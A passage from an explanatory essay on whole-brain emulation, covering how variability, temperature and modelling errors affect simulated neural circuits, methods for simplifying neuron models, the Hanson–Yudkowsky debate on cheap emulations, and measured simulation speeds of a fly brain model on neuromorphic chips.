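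A model can show that such variety is possible, but not that it occurs in animals. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, questioned whether real circuits have such different parameters. Later measurements support a more modest version of the claim. According to *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, any given parameter of the same identified neuron varies two- to sixfold between animals, far less than the hundredfold range in the models.

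A circuit can evidently work without every number being exactly right, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to simplify an emulation. But a random choice of values failed the strict test 98% of the time. The values have to be compatible with each other, so a modeller who measures each current in a different animal could assemble a circuit that doesn't work, even though each number is correct for the animal it came from.

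A later study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (Fournier, Alonso and Marder, 2025), used 100 model circuits that all produced a normal rhythm. The researchers randomly changed either the 27 conductances within the neurons or the 7 synapses between them, and every circuit was more sensitive to changes within the neurons. The rhythm also generally tolerated changes to synapses better when they varied just two conductances at a time in two of the circuits, so the larger number of conductances within the neurons does not seem to be the only reason. Connectomes provide information about synapses but almost none about the currents inside neurons, so for this circuit they leave out the properties to which the rhythm is more sensitive.

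### What heat reveals

Circuits that look the same in ordinary conditions can behave very differently under stress. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, isolated the pacemaker neurons of 14 crabs and slowly warmed them from 11 to 31 °C. The species lives in water of about 8 to 24 °C. Up to 19 °C, all 14 pacemakers sped up in much the same way. At higher temperatures, three kept speeding up, four levelled off or slowed, and seven stopped.

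Even small differences in a neuron's conductances may change how it responds to temperature. Rinberg and colleagues made 15 versions of a simple model neuron by randomly changing three conductances by up to 7.5% each. The versions behaved alike at 11 °C but diverged as the temperature rose.

Alonso and Marder (2020), in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, showed that a modeller may be able to remove a current safely at one temperature but not at another. They built 36 versions of the pyloric circuit that all worked from 10 to 25 °C, then deleted one current at a time. In one version, deleting a certain potassium current slowed the rhythm but left it intact at 10 °C, and silenced the circuit at 25 °C. In another, deleting a different potassium current ruined the rhythm at 10 °C but did little harm at 25 °C. For most types of current, about half of the 36 circuits reacted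 differently to the deletion at the two temperatures.

A modeller who tested the first circuit only at 10 °C would conclude that the current was unnecessary and delete it. That would be right for a crab that always lived at 10 °C. Much of the detail in a brain probably is redundant at any moment, but a test under ordinary conditions can't distinguish what the animal never needs from what it needs only on a hot day. Testing each stress separately isn't enough either. Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, found that the real pyloric rhythm fails at lower temperatures when conditions are also unusually acidic or alkaline.

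Heat is a convenient test for crabs because it affects every channel at once. For an emulated fly, equivalent tests might be hunger, exhaustion, injury or a drug. A modeller might reasonably decide that an emulation needn't survive heat, since it never gets hot, but should make that choice deliberately, because details that protect the animal in heat may also matter in other conditions the emulation will meet.

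### Random and systematic errors

After Eon released its virtual fly, people online disagreed about how accurate an emulation has to be. Optimists pointed to artificial neural networks, which often keep working after engineers delete many of their connections, round off their numbers or add noise. They argued that brains should be at least as tolerant of such changes, since they evolved in much messier conditions than those inside a computer chip. Large brains may be even more tolerant, they suggested, because each neuron matters less.

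Critics replied that those errors are mostly independent of each other, so they tend to cancel out, while a missing signalling pathway pushes many neurons in the same direction. Their example was LSD, which changes a person's experience for hours even though only about 2 to 20 molecules reach the brain for each synapse. Perhaps 1 microgram of a typical 100-microgram dose reaches the brain. That is about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> molecules, and a human brain has between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses.

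A simple calculation supports the critics. It shows that a larger brain is less sensitive to random errors in input strength, but no less sensitive to an error that all excitatory inputs share. Suppose a neuron has 100 excitatory inputs and 95 inhibitory ones, each of strength 1, so excitation exceeds inhibition by 5. If each strength has an independent random error of 20%, the typical error in the total is 0.2 × √195, or 2.8. With a hundred times as many inputs, the excess is 500 and the typical error is only 28, so the relative error falls from 56% to about 6%. But if every excitatory input is 5% too strong, the excess doubles in both cases, from 5 to 10 and from 500 to 1,000.

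Real circuits are not always so finely balanced. According to Minnick and colleagues, the 2024 fly model still worked when its builders changed the strength per synapse by 30% throughout the brain. The overactive odour circuit in Minnick's own simulation resulted mainly from treating 105 neurons, out of more than 172,000 units, as too excitatory. Using the same map, Muñoz Arias found that an odour could set off about 7,900 neurons that then kept themselves active. This stopped when he removed the outputs of the neurons responsible and corrected one that had the wrong sign. A model can therefore tolerate a moderate systematic error across the whole brain, as it did for feeding, yet fail because of a larger error in fewer than one neuron in a thousand, as it did for smell.

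The comparison with artificial networks also has a weakness, because engineers usually delete the connections that matter least, often retrain the network afterwards, and then test it on the task it was trained for. An emulation lacks whatever details the microscope can't detect, whether or not they are important. The variety among crabs doesn't show that brains tolerate random errors either. Each crab's nervous system has adjusted its currents to work together, and Alonso and Marder needed a search algorithm to find combinations that worked across temperatures, because random choices almost never did.

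The optimists had a good reply to the LSD example, which was that the drug has strong effects even on small groups of neurons in a dish. A modeller could therefore discover an error of that kind by comparing a small piece of the model with real tissue, long before simulating a whole brain. Such comparisons would catch many systematic errors with little work, but would miss those that appear only in conditions nobody thought to reproduce in the dish. For example, a comparison at 10 °C would miss a current that the crab needs at 25 °C.

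The table lists the kinds of detail that direct evidence shows matter for at least one behaviour. A particular emulation may not need all of them.

| Detail | Evidence that it matters | For which behaviour | Does a connectome record it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron shape | blocking channels in a grasshopper neuron's branches removes its preference for solid objects | escape | the shape, but not the channels |
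| Ion channels and receptors | flies without one receptor jump abnormally; model crab circuits need some currents only at certain temperatures | escape; stomach rhythms | no |
| Gap junctions | without them, the fly's jump muscle rarely keeps up with the giant fibre | escape; probably smell | in the worm, yes; in current fly maps, no |
| Neuropeptides and other modulators | 53 pairs of worm neurons seem to communicate only outside synapses; modulators restore a crab rhythm stopped by warmth | chewing in crabs; not tested in the worm experiment | no |
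| Glia | astrocytes suppress swimming after repeated failure | giving up in zebrafish | the cells may be visible, but not their activity |
| Synapse counts | shuffling them nearly silences the feeding neuron in fly models | feeding | yes |
| Synaptic change | restoring one gene in the mushroom body restores a fly's short-term memory | learned avoidance | only the state at death |

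## Simplifying a working model, with and without understanding it

Modellers have five main ways to reduce the computing resources a brain model needs. They can merge the compartments of each neuron, replace detailed neurons with point neurons, store numbers less precisely, prune or group connections, or train a network to copy part of the model. Researchers have so far compared these methods only on single neurons and pieces of circuit, because they lack a detailed, validated model of a whole animal. In most of these comparisons, accuracy means agreement with a more detailed model, which may itself differ from the living cell.

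### The fly's motion detectors

The experiment that most resembles the three-stage proposal comes from the Janelia Research Campus. In *Simulating extracted connectomes* (2017), Gornet and Scheffer simulated the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They took the shapes of the neurons from electron microscope images and approximated each synapse to match its known or estimated function. The simulated T4 cells responded most strongly to motion in one direction, as real T4 cells do. Gornet and Scheffer also simplified the neurons in steps, down to a single node each, with one voltage for the whole neuron. The T4 cells still detected the direction of motion, and the simulation was much smaller and faster.

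The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Simulating motion detection in the Drosophila visual system with connectome data* tested the circuit with compressed neuron shapes and with single-node neurons, because a network with the full shape of every neuron took too long to run. Both versions gave the expected responses in all four kinds of T4 cell.

The circuit was well suited to this simplification because T4 cells detect motion without any computation in their branches, as earlier work had suggested and this study confirmed. The same procedure would probably have failed on the grasshopper's collision-detecting neuron, whose preference for solid objects depends on the layout of its branches. The study shows that a modeller can discard neuron shape when modelling one well-understood function, but it provides little evidence about the circuit's other functions.

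### Merging compartments

*An efficient analytical reduction of detailed nonlinear neuron models* (Amsalem, Eyal and colleagues, 2020) presents Neuron_Reduce, the best-measured method for merging compartments, which was developed for neurons of any shape. It relies on transfer resistance, the change in voltage at the cell body per unit of steady current at a point on a branch. If 0.1 nanoamperes at a distant synapse raises the cell body's voltage by 1 millivolt, the transfer resistance is 10 megohms.

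Neuron_Reduce replaces each main branch and all its smaller branches with one unbranched cylinder. It calculates the cylinder's length and width so that transfer resistance covers the same range as in the original. It then moves each synapse to the point on the cylinder where its transfer resistance is unchanged. Synapses in the same compartment share one calculation but keep their own timing.

For a pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, this reduced 642 compartments to 50. With 10,000 synapses, simulating 50 seconds of activity took 2,906 seconds before the reduction and 68.7 seconds after it, a 42-fold speedup. With 100,000 synapses, the speedup can reach about 250-fold. Either reducing the compartments or merging the synapses alone would have saved much less time.

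The reduced cell fired 11.3 times a second, compared with 11.8 for the original. Spike times matched less closely, scoring 0.8 on an index where 1 means that every spike in one model has a matching spike in the other. Across 88 other cells from the cortex, the average score for each cell type ranged from 0.43 to 0.86.

The simplified model mainly loses local events in the branches. Each merged compartment has roughly the average voltage of the twigs it replaces. If one twig in ten produces a local spike of 40 millivolts and the others stay quiet, the average rises by only 4 millivolts, which may be too little to trigger anything. Amsalem and colleagues recommend simulating the full tree when very local events matter. The simplified model also matched the full one poorly when the neuron fired less than about 7 times a second and its synapses used NMDA receptors, whose current depends on the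 local voltage.

Other methods balance accuracy and size differently. *Coding Capacity of Purkinje Cells with Different Schemes of Morphological Reduction* (2019) compared four ways of simplifying Purkinje cells, neurons with very elaborate branches, and the most compact version was not the most accurate. Wybo and Senn (2019), in *A flexible, fast and systematic method to obtain reduced compartmental models*, warn that simplifications designed for one problem "generalize poorly" to others.

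Beck, Deistler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs*, went further and kept only the cell body. They added one learned current to its equation:

C · dV/dt = I<sub>known</sub> + I<sub>learned</sub>

The known part contains the ordinary ion channels. The learned part is a small network that supplies the current the missing branches would have sent. This current depends on the present voltage and a few hidden variables that summarise the branches' past activity. The resulting model needed up to ten times less computing.

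In a related experiment, Beck and colleagues removed the potassium channel from a simple neuron model and trained a network on a single voltage recording to replace it. The replacement behaved like the real channel at voltages that were common in the recording but differed from it at very low and very high ones. A learned part may therefore fail in conditions that its training data didn't cover.

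### Replacing detailed neurons with point neurons

A point neuron has no branches, so it can't show how input to a branch differs from input to the cell body, as *Low-dimensional models of single neurons* (2022) points out. *Automated point-neuron simplification of data-driven microcircuit models* (Rössert, Pozzorini and colleagues, 2016) tries to compensate for this in a whole circuit. Its reference is a detailed model of 31,346 neurons in rat cortex, built by the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland.

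They first moved every synapse to the cell body. A signal from a distant branch normally arrives weaker and more spread out in time, so they gave each synapse a filter that imitates both effects. For the most distant synapses, the filter weakened the signal by more than 90%. They then fitted a point neuron with 14 adjustable numbers to each cell, using data from the detailed circuit in a state meant to resemble a living brain's, which they call the "operating point".

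At the operating point, the simplified circuit's overall activity agreed well with the reference. Its response to a simulated touch on a whisker was also similar. Other tests showed larger differences:

- When the neurons received 93% of the usual background drive, the simplified circuit was too active.
- When the researchers stimulated its incoming fibres, the response at the centre was about 25% weaker, and much less of it reached the edges.
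- The similarity between neighbouring groups of neurons faded over 176 micrometres instead of 284.

The fit failed for 6,412 cells, about a fifth of the total. The researchers gave each one a randomly chosen model from the same cell class, and some inhibitory neurons then fired far too fast.

Most of the individual fits were good, but the whole circuit transmitted signals less effectively, so testing each part separately isn't enough. The dependence on an operating point is also a problem for emulating an animal, because sleep, hunger and fleeing can change that point. *An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins* argues more generally that the right form for a reduced neuron model may depend on conditions in the living brain and on the surrounding network.

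### Storing numbers less precisely

Shorter numbers take up less memory and move through a computer faster, but rounding can change what a neuron does. The integrate-and-fire neuron described earlier rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. A steady current that pushes its voltage towards −42 makes it fire after about 24 milliseconds. Suppose the computer updates the voltage every 0.1 milliseconds, moving it 1/200 of the remaining distance to −42 each time, and stores the result to the nearest 0.05 millivolts. At −47 millivolts the remaining distance is 5 millivolts, so the next step is 0.025, half the smallest change the computer can store. Beyond that point every step rounds to zero, so the voltage sticks near −47 and the neuron never fires.

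This error is systematic, because it holds back every neuron that charges slowly. A programmer can make it random instead by rounding up or down by chance. A step of 0.02 millivolts would become 0.05 in 40% of cases and zero in the rest, so the voltage would rise by the right amount on average. The blog Neurobriefs (2026) describes another approach, "dynamics-aware quantization", which keeps precision where a brain model's overall behaviour depends on it and reduces it elsewhere.

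### Pruning and grouping

Deleting weak connections saves memory, but these connections can together supply much of a neuron's input. Suppose a neuron has 50 partners that contribute ten synapses each and 250 that contribute two each. Dropping all connections of fewer than five synapses removes five sixths of the connections and half of the synapses. If the weak connections are mostly inhibitory, the neuron will become too excitable.

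A modeller may be able to merge similar neurons into one for some behaviours but not others. In the fly models, the feeding response persisted when Muñoz Arias swapped connections among neurons of the same type, so a model of feeding might need only one unit per type. But merging all the Kenyon cells of the smell pathway into one unit would make all odours indistinguishable.

A modeller can also shrink a network by keeping only some of its neurons, but then has to make the remaining connections denser or stronger, which can alter the network's activity. Senk (2026) says a full-size point-neuron model of a piece of cortex avoids this uncertainty. Computers can now run that model faster than real time.

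### Training a network to copy a neuron

To make a distilled model, modellers run a detailed model many times, record its inputs and outputs, and train an artificial network to reproduce the outputs from the inputs. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) reports that a network with a single hidden unit could copy an integrate-and-fire neuron, but a detailed model of a pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex required seven layers with 128 channels each. London told Quanta Magazine that the team had tried many designs and "mostly failed" (*How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron*, 2021).

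In an earlier summary, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2019) attributed the difficulty of copying the cell to its NMDA receptors. A network with one hidden layer could copy even the detailed cell if it had no NMDA receptors, but adding them made seven layers necessary.

The seven-layer network reproduced 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage and ran several orders of magnitude faster. It also assigned each millisecond a probability of containing a spike. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it gave the one with the spike the higher probability about 99% of the time. A network with that score could still predict many false spikes, because real spikes are rare. A neuron that fires once a second has 999 milliseconds without a spike, so a false alarm rate of 0.2% would add about two false spikes for every real one.

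A distilled model also limits later experiments. The network has no ion channels or branches, so a modeller can't block one type of channel. To study a drug or a change in temperature, the modeller would have to return to the detailed neuron model and train a new network on it.

In *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*, Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one network for each of three types of human inhibitory neuron. The reference models were detailed models, about 60 per neuron, each fitted to recordings from that neuron. Each network takes the injected current and a few measured features of the neuron, such as its spike count in a standard test, and predicts the voltage. The detailed simulator took about ten hours to compute 10,000 responses one at a time. The network was 1,940 times faster, or 3,640 times faster when it computed five responses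 at once.

The table compares the errors from copying with the errors that the detailed models already had. The ranges cover the three cell types.

| Measure | Copy compared with detailed model | Detailed model compared with real neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 1.7 to 2.7% | 13 to 24% |
| Number of spikes | 12 to 19% | 35 to 50% |
| Width of a spike | 11 to 13% | 18 to 87% |
| No spikes when there should be some | 1.9 to 2.6% | 0 to 0.6% |
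| Spikes when there should be none | 0% | 2 to 8% |

Copying introduced smaller errors than the detailed models already had, except for missed firing. Ghafourpour and colleagues conclude that better detailed models may be as valuable as better copies. They also caution that they had only one or two recordings from each cell to compare with.

These speeds apply to isolated neurons that receive a constant current. In a brain, each neuron's output becomes other neurons' input, so errors in one copy would give the next copy inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026), which trains networks to reproduce the range of a neuron's possible responses, lists populations of interacting neurons as future work.

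The methods require different kinds of understanding, but none requires knowing what the circuit is for.

| Method | Largest reported saving | What the modeller must understand |
|---|---|---|
| Merging compartments | 250-fold (Amsalem and colleagues) | how current spreads along branches |
| One compartment and a learned current | tenfold (Beck and colleagues) | the ion channels in the cell body |
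| Point neurons | about a hundredfold fewer synapse calculations (Rössert and colleagues) | how branches weaken and delay signals |
| Distilled neurons | 3,640-fold (Ghafourpour and colleagues) | which inputs the neuron will meet |

### Does a large saving require understanding the brain?

Yudkowsky illustrated his objection to Hanson's forecast of large, easy savings with the emulation of a bird. Copying a bird is one thing, but making the copy thousands of times more efficient without knowing how it works is a much stronger claim. His argument has roughly three steps:

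1. To save that much, engineers would have to change how the emulation works.
2. To do this without driving the emulated person insane, they would have to understand its software "in enough detail to write your own de novo AI".
3. A method that powerful could also improve the emulated mind.

If he is right, Hanson's economy of cheap but otherwise ordinary emulated workers wouldn't last, because the engineers who made them cheap could also build AI from scratch or make the workers smarter.

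The results above mostly support Hanson's reply to the first step, that early emulations would contain much unnecessary detail. Neuron_Reduce cut the computation needed to simulate a neuron by up to 250 times using only the physics of its branches, and distillation saved more without using that physics. If the first working emulation divides neurons into compartments but point neurons turn out to be enough, the roadmap's estimates suggest that engineers could achieve much of the saving Hanson describes without learning how the brain thinks.

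Engineers would still need a working emulation to compare a simplified model with. Dueweke (2025) reports on the largest detailed simulation, in which the Allen Institute and its Japanese partners modelled a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with nearly ten million neurons, each divided into many compartments. Engineers could try to cut much of that detail, but the simulated cortex is at rest, so it has no behaviour they could check to see whether a cut did harm.

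If the first working emulation already uses point neurons, cutting computation by another factor of a thousand would mean replacing groups of neurons with something simpler. Engineers would need to know what each group contributes, or train a network to copy it. Yudkowsky's second step is more plausible for this kind of simplification.

The third step assumes that preserving a mind and improving it are the same problem. Merging compartments doesn't show how to make a fly smarter, because it only reproduces what the detailed neuron already did. With trial and error, an engineer who keeps every change that leaves test scores the same could use the same software to keep every change that raises them instead. Helpful changes are probably much rarer than harmless ones, so improvement would be slower, but a project that could run millions of tests might manage both to preserve the mind and to improve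 it. A distilled model is even easier to alter, because engineers can keep training it on new tasks.

### The case for reverse engineering first

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that modellers will have to reverse-engineer the brain before they can emulate it, which means working out what each part does for the animal and why it is there. The alternative is to measure how each neuron responds to its inputs, connect the neurons according to a map, and expect the right behaviour to emerge. He doubts this would work, because a first attempt will almost certainly contain mistakes, and modellers can't locate those mistakes if they don't know what each circuit should do.

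One of his examples is the release of the hormone oxytocin during suckling. Every few minutes, certain neurons fire together and send a pulse of the hormone into the blood, which makes the mother release milk. That description is enough to write a short program that imitates the pulses. Researchers took decades to reproduce them from the properties of individual neurons, even though they knew exactly what behaviour they wanted to produce. Their 2008 model had to include the release of chemicals from the neurons' branches, which textbooks describe as receiving signals.

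Another example is how animals learn to avoid food that made them ill. They form an aversion if nausea follows the food by a few hours, but not if it follows within minutes or after several days. The mechanism seems to involve two chemical changes in neurons. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste, and one lasts about three hours and the other about eight. Someone who characterised these neurons by recording their responses for a few seconds would miss both changes. Byrnes doesn't think this aversion is essential to an emulation, but suspects that ordinary thinking depends on similar slow processes.

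A common reply is that a brain has many circuits but only a few kinds of component, so measuring components is easier than understanding circuits. Byrnes thinks the number of circuits and the number of kinds of component may be similar. Brains contain many strange components, such as three-way synapses in which a branch sends signals instead of receiving them. And the number of distinct functional parts can't be enormous, because about 20,000 genes have to specify all of them and build the rest of the body. He guesses there are at most a few thousand such parts.

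Fly models provide evidence both for and against the need to understand a circuit. The 2024 model produced feeding from wiring and one adjustable number, without anyone having to explain the circuit first. But when Minnick's fly had an overactive sense of smell, her team recognised the fault because biologists already knew how few Kenyon cells should respond to an odour. In a less familiar part of the brain, they might have taken the extra activity for normal. More recordings could help, because they would let a modeller notice that a neuron is too active without knowing what it is for.

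Byrnes's argument is mainly about building the first emulation. If he is right, the three-stage proposal has its stages in the wrong order, because modellers would understand much of the brain before they had a detailed emulation to simplify. That understanding would make simplifying easier. For example, someone who knows what the oxytocin neurons do can replace them with a timer.

Byrnes would prefer to be wrong, because an emulation that nobody understood could provide fast human workers, but people couldn't easily modify it into something more dangerous. Some advocates of uploading disagree with both approaches and would train a network directly on recordings of an animal's senses and movements. That would be distillation applied to a whole animal, so the resulting network would have the same weakness as the model trained on a diary.

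### Blind search

Engineers who don't understand an emulation can still simplify it by trial and error. They make a change, run the tests, and undo the change if the results differ. Software suits this method because engineers can make as many copies as they like and return to a saved version after any failure. In the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman suggested using saved versions and tests on copies to keep emulations loyal.

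The search needs a model that already works and tests that a computer can run thousands of times. This favours quick tests. Suppose one attempted change in ten succeeds, and engineers want 1,000 successes. If each round of tests takes an hour, 10,000 attempts take about 14 months on one machine. If the tests also check whether the simulated fly remembers an odour a day later, and the model runs at the speed of a real fly, the same 10,000 attempts take 27 years. More machines would help, but engineers would be strongly tempted to leave slow behaviours out of the tests.

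The many small improvements that Hanson expected can add up. If each change reduces the computation a model needs by 0.7%, a thousand changes reduce it by a factor of about 1,100. Small errors can also add up. Suppose a simulated hungry fly feeds on sugar in 90% of trials, and each change lowers this by 0.05 percentage points. The modeller runs 400 trials of every new version and compares the result with that of the previous version. Chance alone typically makes two such results differ by about 2 points, so the test can't detect the harm. After a thousand changes, the fly feeds in only 40% of trials, although each version appeared to match the one before it. To detect a single change reliably, the modeller would need almost three million trials of each version.

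The obvious precaution is to compare every version with the original model. After 100 changes, the fly feeds in 85% of trials, and the modeller has a reasonable chance of noticing the error. But by then the changes have only halved the computation the model needs, and undoing any one of them would remove only a hundredth of the error. The modeller has to accept some loss of accuracy, stop, or look for changes that save more computation for the same amount of error.

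If the errors went in random directions, a thousand of them would typically add up to only about 1.6 points. But a method applied to every neuron may push all the errors the same way. In several tests by Amsalem and colleagues, the reduced neuron was more excitable than the original, and the circuit simplified by Rössert and colleagues responded too weakly.

A modeller can correct such drift by adjusting the model after each batch of changes, for example by strengthening all synapses slightly until the fly feeds in 90% of trials again. This restores the tested behaviour but may disrupt others that were correct.

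Some harmful changes are large but affect behaviours that the tests cover badly. Suppose 2% of attempted changes seriously damage some behaviour, and the tests detect 90% of those. Of 1,000 attempts, an average of 20 are harmful and two go undetected. The chance of detecting all the harmful changes is 0.998<sup>1000</sup>, or about 14%. Raising it to 95% would require tests that detect 99.7% of the harmful changes. A blind search offers no protection for behaviours that the tests leave out.

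The detailed model can make the tests much stronger. Modellers can record all its neurons in any situation they like, which nobody can do in a living fly, and check whether the simplified neurons still respond the same way. This helps them find errors before they affect behaviour, and is one of the best reasons to build the detailed model first. The comparison can't reveal faults that the detailed model already had.

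Blind search also has trouble finding two changes that work only in combination. When Rössert and colleagues moved synapses to the cell body without adding filters, many neurons no longer fired at the right times. Adding the filters restored most of the original activity. A search that tried one change at a time would have rejected moving the synapses and never tried the filters. The researchers made both changes together because they understood how a neuron's branches alter a signal, although they didn't need to know what the circuit was computing.

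## How much speed simplification can buy

Cutting the arithmetic in a fly model a thousandfold makes it easy to run the model on a cheaper machine, or to run a thousand flies at once, because separate flies don't need to exchange information. Running one fly a thousand times faster is much harder, because a brain model computes each moment from the one before and so has to run its steps in order. If each step covers 0.1 milliseconds, a simulated second takes 10,000 steps. To run 1,000 times faster than real time, the computer has to finish each step in 0.1 microseconds, about the time light takes to travel 30 metres. Adding machines stops helping once they spend most of each step waiting for data from each other.

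Different uses need different gains. A small robot needs a fly brain that runs in real time on a cheap chip. An engineer testing thousands of simplifications needs to run many copies at once. But extra copies don't shorten a test of next-day memory, so tests of slow behaviours need emulations that run much faster than real time.

In his 2014 model of possible futures, Sandberg calculated how many human emulations a million dollars could run when the first one arrives. When computing power was the last requirement to be met, the number was at most one, and sometimes only a thousandth of one. When scanning or neuroscience came last, hardware had more time to get cheaper. The most common results were then below a thousand, but the top quarter of runs allowed several billion or more, and the top tenth at least 10<sup>16</sup>. He notes that the surplus could be used to run emulations faster instead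 of running more of them, but only as far as the hardware can compute different parts of a brain in parallel.

### Counting operations

A rough formula gives the arithmetic a brain model needs:

operations per simulated second ≈ N·C·f/Δt + M·r·k

The first term is the computation required for the neurons. N is the number of neurons, C is the number of compartments in each, and f is the number of operations required to update one compartment. Δt is the length of a time step, so 1/Δt is the number of updates per second. The second term is the computation required for the synapses. M is the number of synapses, r is the average neuron's firing rate per second, and k is the number of operations per synapse each time a spike arrives.

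This example uses a fly brain with 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and sets both r and k to 10. The detailed model has 1,000 compartments per neuron, 100 operations per compartment and time steps of 0.025 milliseconds. These are round numbers for illustration, since nobody has built such a model. The table shows the model being simplified one change at a time.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Total | Saving so far |
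|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 5.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 5.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> | none |
| One compartment per neuron | 5.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 5.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 990-fold |
| Simpler equations (f = 10) | 5.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 6.1 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 9,200-fold |
| Longer steps (0.1 ms) | 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 1.9 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 29,000-fold |

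After that, simplifying the neurons further can speed up the model by at most another factor of 3.8, because the synapses would still need 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> operations even if the neurons needed none. Larger gains would require removing synapses, merging neurons or replacing whole circuits, which are riskier changes.

If the first working fly emulation had five compartments per neuron instead of 1,000, the same simplifications would make it only about 150 times faster. Today's point-neuron fly models are already so simple that these changes would barely speed them up.

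Simplification may get even closer to the floor than the table suggests. The last row assumes 100 operations per millisecond for each neuron, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs only 4 to 40. At 4 operations, the fly's neurons would need about a ninth as much computation as its synapses.

The formula assumes event-driven simulation, in which the computer works on a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Many programs instead update every synapse at every time step. For this fly, that would take 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> synapse updates per simulated second instead of 5 × 10<sup>8</sup>, a thousand times as many. Switching to event-driven simulation loses no biological detail, so it can be better than simplifying the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that the advantage shrinks in densely connected networks that fire a lot, and that Hodgkin-Huxley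 neurons are hard to simulate this way because their voltages and channels change continuously.

### Why arithmetic stops being the limit

Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres, can do about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second. If arithmetic were the only limit, one H100 would take about 8 seconds to run one second of the detailed fly model. It would run the simplest version about 3,500 times faster than real time, though a real program would run it much more slowly than that.

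Memory is one limit on speed. When a spike arrives, the computer has to look up the strength of each synapse and the address of the receiving neuron, then do a few additions. The additions are quick, but the look-ups are slow because the entries are scattered through memory. If each neuron fires 10 times per second, simulating the fly takes 500 million look-ups per simulated second. At 64 bytes each, they move 32 gigabytes. An H100 can move roughly 3,000 gigabytes a second at best, which limits the simulation to about 94 times real time.

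The fixed time each step takes also limits speed. If starting and finishing a step takes 5 microseconds, the 10,000 steps in a simulated second take 50 milliseconds even when no neuron fires, so the fly can't run more than 20 times faster than real time. The chip would have memory bandwidth to spare and could run about four flies side by side at that speed, since one start-up can serve them all. In this example, most of the modeller's cuts to the arithmetic don't make one fly run any faster.

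Emulating a brain too large for one chip adds a third delay, because the chips have to exchange data about which neurons have fired. Hardware trends have made this delay relatively worse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, while the speed of moving data to and from memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of moving it between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, these rates compound to increases of roughly 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold.

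### Measured speeds for the fly

The best speed measurements for a whole fly brain come from Sandia National Laboratories. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) moved the 2024 point-neuron model onto twelve of Intel's Loihi 2 research chips. These chips are neuromorphic, meaning their design loosely imitates a brain. Each chip has 120 small processors available for neurons. Each processor stores its neurons and synapses in its own memory and sends spikes to the others as short messages.

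They compared the chips with two programs on conventional computers: Brian 2, the simulator in which the fly model originally ran, and STACS, which spread the model over eight processes. In one test they stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons, and in the others they made every neuron fire at random at a fixed average rate. The table converts the run times into speed factors, where 1 means real time.

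| System | Sugar test | All neurons at 1 Hz | All at 10 Hz | All at 40 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian 2 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| STACS | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Loihi 2, 0.1 ms steps | 19 | 3.6 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Loihi 2, 1 ms steps | 81 | 5.6 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

The figure of 81 was measured when the simulated brain was almost inactive. Only about 0.3% of the neurons fired in the sugar test, and the average over the whole network was 0.1 spikes per second. At 10 spikes per second, the same chips ran slower than a living fly's brain. They were about 360 times faster than Brian 2 in the sugar test, but only 3 times faster at 40 Hz.

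The formula's two terms, neuron updates and spike deliveries, explain most of this pattern. Lengthening the steps from 0.1 to 1 millisecond cuts the number of neuron updates tenfold but leaves the number of spikes to deliver unchanged. In the sugar test, where there were few spikes to deliver, the longer steps made the simulation more than four times faster. At 40 Hz, where delivering spikes took most of the time, they made it only 1.2 times faster.

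Even in the quiet brain, each 0.1-millisecond step took about 5.4 microseconds, more than fifty times too long for a speed factor of 1,000.

Wang and colleagues fitted the network on twelve chips by letting a neuron's incoming connections share one memory entry if they had the same strength. Some neurons receive input from more than 10,000 others, too many connections to store separately in a processor's small memory. But many of those connections have the same strength, so their spikes have the same effect on the receiving neuron. With shared entries, no neuron needed more than 165. The drawback is that a neuron that fires has to send a separate message for every connection. With 15 million connections and neurons firing at 40 Hz, that comes to about 600 million messages per simulated second. The method also requires connection strengths that never change, so the simulated fly can't learn.

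They made several other changes to fit the hardware:

- They merged all the synapses from one neuron to another into a single connection, which reduced 50 million synapses to 15 million connections. Since these synapses all have the same delay, merging them changes nothing in the model's behaviour.
- They limited the strength of the 1,091 strongest connections, about 0.007% of the total. Some neurons then fired more than they should.
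- The simulated sugar signal raised the taste neurons' voltage gradually instead of making them fire directly, and the most active neurons fired less as a result.
- With 1-millisecond steps, they rounded the synaptic delay of 1.8 milliseconds and the neurons' 2.2-millisecond pause after each spike to 2 milliseconds.

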